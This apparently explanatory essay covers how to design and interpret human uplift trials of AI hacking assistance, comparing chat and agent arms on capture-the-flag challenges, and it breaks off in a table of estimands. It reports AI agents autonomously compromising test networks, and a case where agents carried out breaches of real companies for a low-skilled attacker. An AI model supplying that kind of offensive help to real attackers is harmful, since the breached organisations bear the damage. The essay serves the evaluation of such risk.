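# Separating the model from its scaffold and tool permissions when AI hacking uplift trials compare chat and agent arms

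## What chat and agent arms are, and what differs between them

A human uplift trial measures how much better people perform a task when they have access to an AI system. In offensive cybersecurity, the task is to attack a test system, and the worry behind such trials is that AI may let people with little skill carry out attacks that once took an expert. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called *arms*, give each arm different tools and count the successes. The control arm works without AI, often with ordinary internet search and the usual software. *Uplift* is the change in people's results caused by access to the AI system, and researchers estimate it by subtracting the control arm's result from the result of an arm with AI.

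In an invented trial, ninety participants are split evenly into three arms. Six people (20%) succeed in the control group. Nine (30%) succeed in the *chat arm*, where participants exchange text with a model and run every command themselves. Eighteen (60%) succeed in the *agent arm*, where participants direct a model that runs commands and reads their output itself. The uplift over the control group is 10 percentage points for chat and 40 for the agent. The 30-point difference between the two AI arms is hard to explain because such arms usually differ in much more than who runs the commands.

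*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines an uplift study as a randomised trial that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on an outcome, and notes that AI organisations use "uplift" in contradictory ways. OpenAI, for instance, has applied it to changes between model versions rather than to changes in what people can do. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer because some studies find no improvement. The sixteen researchers they interviewed, all with experience of uplift studies, described very different control groups: some may use only basic internet search, while others may consult human experts or alternative software. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows what the control group could use.

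### The flag, and why assignment must be random

Cyber trials need a clear test of success, such as a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. This is a deliberately vulnerable test system containing a hidden text string, the flag, and submitting the flag solves the challenge. Categories include cryptography, web applications and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Some trials use longer attack chains, in which each step depends on the one before. These can show partial progress, while a single flag shows only whether the challenge was solved.

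CTF contests already produce plenty of data on people with and without AI, but their results don't isolate the uplift from AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) covers NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box, in which 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the agent teams completed a challenge, against 46% of the human-only teams. But the teams chose which way to register, and those with a working agent may well have been keener or better prepared than casual entrants. The agent teams' advantage in solve rate shrank from 3.2 times across all participants to 1.69 times among the top 5%. Agents may help weaker players most, but a large number of casual entrants on the human-only side could produce the same pattern.

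Skill can also be a source of selection bias. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the platform's finding that leading teams use agents, along with falling median solve times. If strong teams are more likely to adopt agents, the difference between users and non-users partly reflects ability the teams already had. Random assignment removes this problem, apart from chance imbalances, because skill no longer affects who gets the agent.

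### Why evaluators want an agent arm

Trials could once give their AI group only a chatbot, but chatbots are no longer the strongest help available. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which participants with chatbots almost never completed the harder attack chains. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code later solved the same challenges with little guidance. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, said that two OpenAI models had autonomously compromised a simulated company network. The network was hardened and, unlike a CTF challenge, whose author builds in a way to win, it had no planted attack path, according to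 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

Results like these give evaluators a reason to doubt that a chat arm alone still represents what an attacker would use. However, they do not measure uplift, because they show only what the software can do on its own. A trial with human participants is needed to measure how much a novice gains by directing it, or loses by directing it badly.

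*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is an early study of a person working with an agent. A single novice used CAI, an open-source agent framework for security work that they had not used before, and tried to match the previous year's 29 contestants on a reconstructed version of their challenges. Because the study had one participant and no random assignment, it cannot separate the agent's contribution from the novice's own aptitude.

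### One challenge in both arms

A challenge might use a small website on an isolated server. A file on the server holds the flag, and a flaw in the site makes the file reachable.

In the chat arm, the participant describes the site to the model and asks where to start. The model answers with an explanation and a command. The participant copies the command into a terminal, runs it, and pastes some or all of the output back into the chat. The model interprets the output and proposes the next command. This continues until the participant finds the flag, runs out of time or gives up. The model receives only what the participant pastes, so it may never receive a crucial line that looks unimportant to a novice.

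People who run commands for a chat assistant tend to do less thinking of their own than one might expect. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 contestants in a live 24-hour CTF access to a chat assistant and recorded the conversations. The median time between a suggested command and the participant's message with its output was 23 seconds. Participants rejected less than 1% of suggested commands. The challenge author, who reviewed some of the logs, judged that users were in effect an interface between the AI and the system. At 23 seconds a turn, a hundred commands take about 38 minutes, including the time the commands take to run.

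In the agent arm, a program takes over the copying. The participant types in the goal. The *scaffold*, the software around the model (many sources call it a harness), sends this goal to the model with a description of the tools it may use. The model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back to the model for its next decision. The loop stops when the model finds the flag, when it reaches a limit the researchers set, or when the participant interrupts. While it runs, the participant can watch, offer a hint or tell the model to change direction.

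Tang and colleagues describe a case in which human steering helped an agent solve a challenge it had failed. The agent had to examine a program with a graphical window on a machine with no display, and it used up its budget trying to run the program. When the agent's developers returned to the challenge, a person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to inspect more of the code. The developers revisited five failed challenges and solved two of them with this kind of steering. But they knew their own product well, and the agent was getting another try at each challenge, so the two extra solves are a poor guide to how much an ordinary participant's steering would help.

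Studies differ in how much human steering their rules allow. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) sorts contest entries into three modes. In the "human-in-the-loop" mode, people run the tools, much as in a chat arm. In the "autonomous" mode, people may start, stop and monitor the agent but may not intervene while it works. In the "hybrid" mode, people and the agent share the work, and this mode is the closest to an agent arm as defined here. The 17 human-in-the-loop teams solved an average of 2.7 challenges, the two autonomous teams 5.5 and the three hybrid teams 7.7. These results are only suggestive, because the teams chose their own mode and, as Xi and colleagues warn, may have differed in experience and engineering effort.

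### What makes up a condition

The word "chatbot" or "agent" describes only part of what participants receive. Paskov and colleagues observe that the treatment in an uplift study typically includes a particular model, system prompts, safety filters and auxiliary tools, and that a provider can change any of these without announcing it. The table lists the components that matter when a cyber trial has both chat and agent arms. The values are illustrative, and real studies differ from them in both directions.

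| Component | What it means | Typical chat value | Typical agent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning setting | The exact release, and how long it works on a problem before answering | The release that the chat product offers, at its default setting | A release that the researchers select, often at a high setting |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals, and filters that block harmful requests | Standard consumer protections | Developer-access protections, sometimes with a research exemption |
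| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text | General advice on being helpful | The goal, the rules of the exercise and instructions for the tools |
| Scaffold | The software around the model | A web page that passes messages back and forth | A loop that runs commands and returns their output |
| Tools | Programs and rights available to the model | None, or web search | A shell (a command line), security programs, perhaps administrator rights |
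| Network access | Machines that the model can reach | None directly; the participant's computer reaches the target | The test network, sometimes the internet as well |
| Context handling | Which earlier text the model still sees | The conversation so far, including whatever the participant pasted | Full command output, with older text cut or summarised |
| Attempts | Fresh starts on a challenge | As many new chats as the participant cares to open | A fixed number of runs |
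| Tokens | The word fragments that a model reads and writes, and that providers charge for | A message allowance | A spending limit per challenge |
| Clock time | Time allowed for the work | One long session, with much of it spent reading and copying | The same session, or a shorter limit on each run |
| Operator skill and training | What the person knows about security and about this AI system | Everyday familiarity with chatbots and a short introduction | Little prior experience, or a developer at the controls |

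*Tool permissions* covers the rows on tools and network access, which together include everything the model may use, from a shell to the open internet. A chat arm can have some of these too, so "chat" in a study's title doesn't mean the study tested a bare model. The assistant that Tang and colleagues built gave the model tools and a searchable store of CTF knowledge, although the contestants still ran the commands on their own machines.

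*Context handling* needs its own row because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. A long attack may generate far more output than that, and the scaffold then selects what to drop. If it drops a password the model found earlier, the model may have to find it again.

The rows for attempts, tokens and time describe the *budget*, which researchers may also express in money. The two arms' budgets are often in units that can't be converted into each other. Tang and colleagues ran their agents separately from the contestants, on the same challenges and with models the contestants could also use. An agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had up to three attempts per challenge, with spending limits of $3, $5 and $10. The contestants had 24 hours, so readers can't tell from these figures alone which side had the larger budget.

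Two arms can also differ in the first two rows even if they use a model with the same name. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that what appeared to be the same model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier snapshot was no longer available. If one arm runs in March and the other in May, they may not be testing the same thing. Refusals also depend on the operator. In the contest logs of Tang and colleagues, 91% of the errors that came from safeguards occurred in conversations with people new to AI tools, some of whom had phrased an innocent contest task in a way that made it look like a request for someone's private data.

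That example belongs under *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompts, tools, settings and user training. Elicitation has no row of its own in the table because it affects most of the other rows. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model achieved in a study and what it could have achieved with better elicitation. Elicitation seems to depend a good deal on human effort. When AISI used models with coding-agent scaffolds to look for misconfigurations in its own cloud systems, the methods that staff put more work into gave more conclusive results. Among the contestants Tang and colleagues studied, people who reported more experience with AI succeeded in 62% of their exchanges on a task, compared with 27% for people who reported little. Some of that difference may come from security knowledge, since the study did not assign participants'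 experience levels.

One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies often fail to distinguish how well people use an AI system now from how well they will use it after a few years of practice. The distinction matters when comparing chat and agent arms because participants may have years of practice with chatbots and none with agents.

### When the agent arm wins

In the example with ninety participants, the agent arm was 30 points ahead of the chat arm. The chat arm might have used last year's model through a consumer website, while the agent arm used a new model with looser filters, internet access and three attempts at each challenge. Autonomy could then account for the whole lead, but so could the newer model, the looser filters or the extra attempts. Random assignment made the people in the two arms alike on average, but it didn't equalize the conditions listed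 in the table. The agent arm is a *bundled treatment*, a condition that changes several things at once. The trial estimates the effect of the whole bundle, which is useful only if that was the *estimand*, the exact quantity the researchers set out to estimate.

A difference in a single row can produce a gap of this size. With Sonnet 4.5 fixed, the four scaffolds that Tang and colleagues tested solved between 3 and 12 of the 17 challenges, or 18% to 71%. Averaged over the same four scaffolds, the solve rate was 49% with Sonnet 4.5 and 15% with the weaker Claude Haiku 3.5. These agents worked without participants, and a person using them might narrow or widen such differences, so the figures do not carry over directly to a trial. Still, the differences are large enough that nobody should assume a 30-point lead comes from autonomy.

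A tie would be just as hard to interpret, because an agent arm with an old model could match a chat arm with a new one even if running its own commands helps a model a great deal. Of the eleven components, only the scaffold and the tools must differ for one arm to be chat and the other agent, though changing them also requires some changes to the system prompt and context handling. Researchers don't have to give the two arms different model releases, filters or numbers of attempts.

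## Two published comparisons and what they can show

Two sets of results from 2026 compare chat assistance with agents on the same hacking challenges. RAND, an American research institute, ran a trial with chatbots and later gave the same challenges to an agent. Tang and colleagues recorded people using a chat assistant in a live contest, then ran agents on the contest's challenges. Neither group set out to isolate the effect of letting a model run its own commands, and neither set of results can isolate it. Both can help answer narrower questions, which a reader can identify by going through the components of each comparison.

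### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned the trial, and Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, half of them with AI tools and half without. The challenges covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and they included three complete attack chains. The AI tools were chatbots running leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

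The uplift for complete attack chains was mostly statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more.

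Rough arithmetic supports the word "limited". If the two skill tiers were about equal in size, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not. With invented completion rates of 38% with AI and 20% without, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point uplift would run from about −2 to 38 points. The comparison between tiers is even less precise. If technical participants had completion rates of 55% and 50%, the 13-point difference between the tiers' uplifts would have a margin of error of about ±30 points. A trial of this size can therefore miss a large effect, so its statistically insignificant results are not evidence that chatbots were useless.

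The speed ratios have a different weakness, because they cover only people who finished. Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start, but access to AI may change who finishes. If a chatbot helps some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their long times raise the AI group's average and make the time saving look smaller than it was.

Uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would help equally at every step. They suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going. The help may have faded because the 2025 models lacked the knowledge for later steps, or because they had it but lost track of the context as participants had to copy longer and longer output back and forth. The difference matters when comparing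 chat with agents, because a newer model would fix the first problem, while an agent might fix the second even with the old model.

Models also refused queries from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants, or about one in five AI users overall, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from these models with these safeguards.

### The re-run with an agent

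Sperisen and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the trial, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved each challenge in less than an hour, and all the challenges together cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only to work around programs that had stopped responding.

Much more than the interface changed between the trial and these results, so comparing them does not show that agents succeed where chatbots fail.

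| Component | Trial | Re-run | Which side the change favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Five models from 2025 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Re-run |
| Who runs the commands | The participant | Claude Code, through a shell | Re-run, probably |
| Operator | Novices and technical participants | Researchers who knew the challenges | Re-run |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge | Trial |
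| Refusals | Half of the AI users met at least one | No mention of refusals; human help only with hung processes | Re-run, probably |
| State of the target | No mention of leftover progress | One model used progress that another had left | Re-run |
| Assignment | Random, with a control group | No participants and no control group | Neither |

Time is the only component that puts the agent at a disadvantage, so extra time can't explain its success. But hours aren't directly comparable between the two settings, because an agent can issue its next command within seconds, while a novice has to read, copy and paste.

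The operator row is harder to judge. The researchers kept security knowledge out of their prompts, so they imitate novices fairly well in that respect. But someone who knows a challenge can tell a hung process from a slow one, while a novice might wait an hour for a program that had stopped or interrupt one that was about to succeed. The effect may be small, but only a trial with actual novices would measure it.

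The leftover progress is an interesting finding, but it is also a measurement flaw. An attack changes its target, for instance by creating an account or leaving a file behind, and one model used what another had already achieved. This saved time and money, so that run took less of both than a fresh attack would have. Researchers can avoid the problem by restoring the target to its original state before each run.

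On the harder chains, almost everyone failed, with or without AI, while the agent solved them all. Chance differences between groups of people can't plausibly explain that gap, so the lack of random assignment matters less here. Random assignment also would not have solved the main problem, because a randomised agent arm with Opus 4.6 would still have differed from the old chat arm in both model and interface.

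### The two missing combinations

Model generation and interface matter most for the comparison. They give four combinations, and RAND has results for two of them.

| | Participants with a chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **2025 models** | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | No result |
| **2026 models** | No result | Solved every challenge |

Suppose that 2% of people complete a hard chain with a 2025 chatbot, and that the 2026 agent always completes it. If the 2025 models would have reached 95% in an agent, the move to an agent could explain nearly all of the jump. If novices chatting with the 2026 models would have reached 95%, the newer models could explain it instead. If both figures would have been 5%, success takes both a new model and an agent. This would be an *interaction*, where the effect of one component depends on the level of another, and there would be no single right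 way to divide the 98 points between them. RAND's results are consistent with all three possibilities.

In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reports that agents with Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nine of ten web challenges. Two of these models were also in RAND's trial. Several solves had an expected cost of less than a dollar, counting failed attempts. But in a broad-scope version of the tasks, performance fell and costs rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Opus 4.1, another model from RAND's trial, solved 10 of 17 contest challenges in one scaffold that Tang and colleagues tested and only 2 in another. These results suggest that at least some 2025 models could have done more on RAND's challenges as agents than as chatbots. However, the tasks were different, and the spread for Opus 4.1 means that the models'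 scores as agents would depend heavily on the choice of scaffold.

The evidence for 2026 models in a chat window is less direct. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone with 80% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models have since exceeded the trend. RAND dates its chatbots to August 2025 and the capabilities in its re-run to April 2026. Over those eight months, the task length would a little more than triple at that pace, or double at AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling. Either way, the change of model was substantial. But AISI's figures describe models that work autonomously, and they don't measure how much a novice with a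 chat window would gain from the same improvement.

### Which of RAND's conclusions survive

RAND's main conclusion is that offensive capabilities out of reach for non-experts in 2025 are now broadly accessible. This holds up well as a claim about the new model, scaffold and shell combined, because we don't need to know which component made the difference to tell whether these challenges still stop a person with little knowledge. Sperisen and colleagues say that users without any cyber expertise can solve all the challenges if they can install Claude Code. That is a reasonable inference from the simple prompts, but it is untested because no such users took part.

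Evidence from real attacks makes the inference more plausible. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 1,000 recovered agent sessions. The attacker gave mostly vague instructions, and the agents supplied much of the technical work that he seemed unable to do. The case shows that such breaches happen, but it gives no success rate, because nobody knows how many similar attackers failed. It also doesn't show how the same man would have done with a chatbot.

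RAND also considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. The challenges don't fully support that assumption, because the targets were passive and had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues point out that such tests leave out whatever help AI gives to the defending side. Their call for evaluations with active defenders is better supported, because a test that an agent passes completely for a few dollars can no longer distinguish a good agent from a better one, whatever the reason for its success.

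RAND's report doesn't show that agents, as opposed to better models, made the difference, though its title, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, suggests it. The text is more careful and compares AI capabilities of April 2026 with the language models of 2025. Data on misuse can't settle the question either. Anthropic found that, among accounts it had banned, the platform, whether direct programming access or Claude Code, had no bearing on how high-risk a user's actions were. But the users had chosen their platforms, and the analysis covered the risk of their actions, not how often an interface helps someone succeed.

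### Seventeen challenges, one chat assistant and twelve agents

Tang and colleagues avoid the two largest problems in RAND's comparison. The challenges, models and period were broadly the same on both sides. Tang and colleagues wrote all 17 challenges for the event with help from a security firm, so the models' training data is unlikely to have included solutions. Nine challenges were easy (300 points each), six were medium (500) and two were hard (1,000). Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study.

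The chat assistant, CTFriend, was a web page where participants could pick a model. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and the implementation appendix also describes support for Google's Gemini and for OpenAI models. Participants who could use other companies' models did not have quite the same choice of models as the agents. The only tool the appendix describes is the searchable store of CTF knowledge.

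On the agent side, Tang and colleagues combined the three Claude models with four scaffolds. One is Claude Code, the agent from RAND's re-run. Two others, the NYU agent and Cybench, come from academic projects and specialise in CTF challenges. The fourth is a proprietary security assistant from a team that did well in the NeuroGrid contest. Tang and colleagues call NeuroGrid an AI-only contest, but Help Net Security describes its AI teams as having human oversight, so the assistant's good result there does not prove what it can do unaided. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved.

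| Scaffold | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 | Average solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary assistant | 12 | 10 | 3 | 49% |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 | 43% |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| Cybench | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12% |
| **Average solve rate** | **49%** | **35%** | **15%** | **33%** |

Counts of solved challenges are more reliable than some of the paper's other figures. The appendix gives the NYU agent a best score of 4,300 points, but its seven solves with Sonnet 4.5 are worth 3,000. Tang and colleagues also report the gap between humans and agents in each category as a sum over several challenges, so those gaps need careful reading. In the mixed category "Other", agents lead by 55.62 points over five challenges, or about 11 per challenge. In reverse engineering, humans lead by 10.47 points, or about 3.5 per challenge.

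The claim that the best agent needed only about a fifth of the human running time is also doubtful. According to the main text, the proprietary assistant with Sonnet 4.5 reached its 4,900 points in roughly four hours of cumulative runtime, but its average times per challenge add up to almost 15 hours over the 17 challenges. Perhaps the shorter figure leaves out time the assistant spent on challenges it never solved, but a contestant's 24 hours include time spent on unsolved challenges.

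### Were the players the bottleneck?

Tang and colleagues conclude that the human players often limited the results more than the models' reasoning did. They say that agents that write their own prompts and use tools themselves avoid this limit and outperform most human teams. The best agent would have come second among the human teams.

A direct test of this claim would keep the model and its tools the same and change only the player, for example by having a security professional use CTFriend. The comparison with the agents changes much more than the player, because an agent also gets a shell, up to three fresh starts, and the full output of every command. If an agent does better than a person with a chat window, the cause may be the person's poor prompting or any of these other differences.

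The human side of the comparison is not really a chat arm either, because the published solve rates cover all teams in the contest. More than half of the contestants were outside the study and may have used other AI tools or none. The rates are all multiples of 1/43, which implies 43 teams, and together they give an average of 4.3 solved challenges per team. Seven of the twelve agent combinations solved fewer, including Cybench with Sonnet 4.5, a strong model working without a human player. Removing the human is therefore not enough to get a good result, and the agents' lead comes mostly from two scaffolds with two models.

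The chat logs also show that contestants could have used the assistant better. A trained coder graded 1,430 prompts on whether they gave the model the necessary information, context and constraints. The coder rated 329 (23%) as high quality, 564 (39%) as medium and 537 (38%) as low. Participants who reported more experience with AI wrote better prompts and succeeded more often.

However, the same logs contain many mistakes that look like the model's own. The coder recorded 214 errors of logic and 182 fabrications, compared with 63 tool problems and 19 refusals. Poor prompts may have caused some of the logic errors and fabrications, since a model that lacks information tends to guess. Wrong answers may also have led to poor prompts, because a participant who gets several of them on a hard challenge may stop writing carefully. One person did all the coding and could see each prompt's result,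 so they may have judged a prompt more harshly when the exchange failed.

The measure of AI experience is another complication, because the survey graded it by how many security challenges a participant had previously solved with AI. As one would expect, people who had already solved such challenges with AI went on to solve more of them, and their better prompts may be only part of the reason. Some of the groups are also very small. Tang and colleagues cite a group of three people, two of whom completed at most one challenge, to show that security knowledge is of little use without AI skill.

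A finding about "answer shopping" has a more basic problem. Some weak players kept resubmitting the whole challenge to the model in the hope of a better answer. The main text reports a 13% success rate for this, compared with 27% for novices in general, and concludes that it brought no advantage. But the appendix defines the same 13% as the share of cases that failed. If the appendix is right, the figure doesn't support the conclusion.

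Players could also raise the results. The challenge author reviewed a small sample of logs and found that participants who pasted in only the challenge text did, at best, about as well as the autonomous agents. One team that added its own knowledge solved the entire first part of a hard challenge about the software of an unknown hardware device, which was more than any agent had managed. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that what players contribute to the chat affects their results, for better and for worse. It doesn't establish that players held the results back more than the models or the chat interface did.

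### Is the model the dominant limit?

Tang and colleagues call model capability "the dominant bottleneck" for the agents and say that it sets the ceiling on performance, because even good scaffolds did badly with Haiku 3.5. This could be true of agents even if players were the main limit in chat, but the grid doesn't support the claim as stated.

The scaffold averages run from 12% to 49%, a span of 37 points, and the model averages run from 15% to 49%, a span of 34 points. By this measure the scaffold matters slightly more, but the order depends on which scaffolds and models are in the grid, because adding one poor enough performer can make either component look dominant. Without Cybench, the scaffold span falls to 22 points and the model span grows to 41. Without Haiku 3.5, the scaffold span grows to 50 points and the model span falls to 13.

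The averages also hide an interaction between model and scaffold. Changing the scaffold moves the result by nine challenges (53 points) with Sonnet 4.5, but by only two (12 points) with Haiku 3.5. Tang and colleagues are right that a good scaffold can't rescue a weak model, but in their data a weak scaffold limits a strong model about as severely. Changing the model from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5 gained nine challenges in the proprietary assistant but only two in Cybench. Sonnet 4.5 in Cybench solved three challenges, the same number as Haiku 3.5 in each of the other three scaffolds.

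The model comparisons are cleaner than the scaffold comparisons because, within one scaffold, the machine and tools stayed the same while the model changed. Budgets differed to allow for the models' different prices. Three attempts at a challenge could cost up to $18 in total with Sonnet 4.5, $45 with Opus 4.1 and $9 with Haiku 3.5. Opus 4.1 still did worse than Sonnet 4.5, despite its higher limit.

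The hardware, prompts and operators changed along with the scaffold, so some of the 37 points come from them. The proprietary assistant ran on a server with 64 processor cores and 756 GB of memory. Claude Code and the NYU agent ran on a virtual machine with 8 cores and 7.4 GB, and Cybench ran on a Mac. The virtual machine and the Mac had ARM processors, which can't directly run programs compiled for the Intel-type processors in ordinary PCs, so agents on those machines may have needed a workaround. For Claude Code, Tang and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt and reported the best one. The team behind the proprietary assistant ran it themselves and presumably knew how to get the most out of it.

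Some of the difference also comes from tools that happened to be built into a scaffold. The two better-performing scaffolds let the model type ordinary commands and install software, while the NYU agent and Cybench relied on custom commands or a fixed set of tools. For example, the NYU agent failed the web challenges because its network tool couldn't hold an interactive session. The "scaffold effect" might have been smaller if the agent had been given a normal terminal.

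Each cell is also a single set of results on only 17 challenges. The difference between 12 and 11 solves means very little, and even the larger differences might change with another set of challenges. Still, the fall from 12 solves to 3 with a different model in the same scaffold is the clearest evidence in either comparison that one component alone can greatly change a result.

### What the human contributed in pair hacking

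The proprietary assistant's developers solved two of its five failed challenges by steering it, which Tang and colleagues call *pair hacking*. The two solves raised the assistant's score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, putting it ahead of every human team and every other agent. Tang and colleagues take this as support for keeping a human in the loop.

The solve that involved a graphical program suggests that some of the person's help only made up for limits in the agent's environment. The agent's sandbox, the isolated machine it worked on, was *headless*, meaning it had no display. A contestant with a laptop would not have had this problem, so the environment favoured the human side. The person did give real guidance by steering the agent towards the program's code. But the blocked file they supplied was only a standard list of common passwords. Supplying it made up for the agent's limited network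 access and required no insight into the challenge.

Researchers could have given the sandbox a virtual display and allowed the download without involving a person. The agent might then have solved the challenge alone, or stayed stuck until someone told it to inspect more of the code. The two solves combine human advice, wider permissions and an extra attempt.

Other agents faced similar obstacles. Tang and colleagues report that some agents seemed unable to use certain tools because they lacked administrator rights, which were withheld for security reasons. They conclude that problems with the environment did not reduce the agents' performance, because some agents scored highly. High scores don't show this, since the agents might have scored even higher with a display, the blocked file and administrator rights. On the hard hardware challenge, Tang and colleagues themselves name environmental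 problems as the reason no agent got further.

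## Deciding which difference the study should measure

If Tang and colleagues had randomly assigned contestants to their chat assistant or the proprietary agent, a higher solve rate in the agent group would have been an effect of what that group received. But that group would still have received a shell, fresh starts and a 64-core server along with the autonomy. A trial can therefore measure the combined effect of several components correctly, and researchers can still attribute that effect to the wrong one.

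Methodologists distinguish internal validity from construct validity. As Paskov and colleagues use the terms, *internal validity* depends on whether the assumptions needed to identify a causal effect hold within the study. *Construct validity* depends on whether what the researchers did matches the concept they meant to study, and an ill-defined treatment threatens it. A comparison of a new agent with an old chatbot has this defect if the result is reported as "the effect of autonomy". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a well-identified effect on a badly chosen outcome measure is "a credible answer to the wrong question". A badly chosen pair of arms causes the same problem, and recruiting more participants makes the estimate more precise without fixing it.

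### Success as a function of what people get

Some notation makes it easier to see what a trial compares. Statisticians often define causal effects through *potential outcomes*, the results that each participant would have under each condition, including conditions the participant never experiences. For a hacking trial, let

Yᵢ(m, s, p, b, o)

equal 1 if participant i would solve the challenge and 0 if not, given model m, scaffold s, tool permissions p, budget b and operator behaviour o. Operator behaviour means how the person prompts, checks and steers the system. The person's existing skill belongs to i, and m can include the model's safeguards and reasoning setting.

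Each participant experiences one combination, so nobody can observe the difference between two potential outcomes for the same person. Random assignment solves this for averages. Apart from chance, the success rate in the chat arm is what the agent arm's rate would have been if its members had used chat. With E for the average over participants, a trial of an old chatbot against a new agent estimates

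E[Y(new, loop, shell, $10 per challenge, supervising)] − E[Y(old, web page, no tools, message allowance, copying)].

All five inputs change between the two terms. To attribute the difference to one input, researchers need two terms that differ only in that input. Scaffold and permissions are the exception, because both must differ between chat and agent. We call this pair the *interface*.

### When "agent" means several things

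Treating Y(agent) as a single quantity requires an assumption called *consistency*, meaning that if a participant used the agent, the observed result equals that participant's Y(agent). This assumption fails if "agent" covers several products that would give the same person different results, because Y(agent) then has no single value.

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) illustrates the problem with surgery. A hospital may assign a patient to surgery, but the outcome can depend on which of three surgeons operates. The paper therefore writes the outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is its version. Researchers can ignore k if the version doesn't affect the outcome they are measuring, but it may still affect other outcomes. A slow server, for instance, might not change whether participants solve a challenge within eight hours,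 but it would change how long they take.

Random assignment still gives a meaningful result when versions of the treatment differ. VanderWeele and Hernan call a treatment in a particular version a *regime*, and a treatment together with the rule for assigning its versions a *policy*. A trial that randomises only the treatment estimates the effect of the policy, even if nobody recorded who got which version. But the result depends on the mix of versions in the study.

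Suppose an agent with administrator rights succeeds for 70% of participants, the same agent without those rights for 30%, and the chat arm for 45%. In a trial where 60% of the agent users have the rights, the agent arm's success rate is 54%, which is 9 percentage points above chat. In a trial where 20% have them, it is 38%, which is 7 points below chat. Each result holds for its own mix of users, but neither supports the general claim that agents beat chat. VanderWeele and Hernan similarly point out that even when a treatment is better than its control on average, a version of the control that few people received might have beaten every version of the treatment.

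Comparing versions within an arm takes more care, because people may end up with different versions for reasons that also affect their success. The contestants studied by Tang and colleagues picked their own model, so a higher success rate among one model's users could partly reflect their skill. Researchers who want to compare models have to assign them at random too, or adjust for everything that influences both the choice of model and the result.

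Decision-makers sometimes want the average effect over a mix of versions. VanderWeele and Hernan note that one excellent surgeon can't perform every operation, so a health authority comparing surgery with radiation needs the average over the surgeons it has. Similarly, a government estimating the risk from novice attackers may want the average over the agents that novices use. A trial's average is useful for this only if the mix in the trial resembles the mix outside it. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) examines this difficulty for treatments such as "prevention of obesity", which people can carry out in many ways.

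Researchers can sensibly stop splitting a treatment into versions when the remaining variation is unlikely to change the outcome. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* observes that most treatments come in variations if one looks closely enough. Its example is starting breastfeeding, which covers different durations, exclusive or supplemented feeding, and breast or bottle. In a hacking trial, researchers can ignore the colour of the terminal, but not administrator rights, the reasoning setting or the number of fresh starts.

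### Three differences and the decisions they serve

An invented example shows how much the choice of estimand matters. Suppose researchers test all four combinations of model and interface, including the two missing from RAND's results, with the same budget, safeguards and training in each. The success rates are as follows.

| | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 10% | 25% |
| **New model** | 30% | 80% |

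These numbers support at least three estimands, each suited to a different decision.

| Estimand | Comparison | Result | Claim that it supports | Decision that it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product difference | New model in agent against old model in chat | 70 points | Novices given this agent product succeed more often than novices given that chat product | Whether to release the product |
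| Interface effect | Agent against chat, same model | 50 points with the new model, 15 with the old | With this model, letting it run commands raises novices' success | Which safeguards agent products need |
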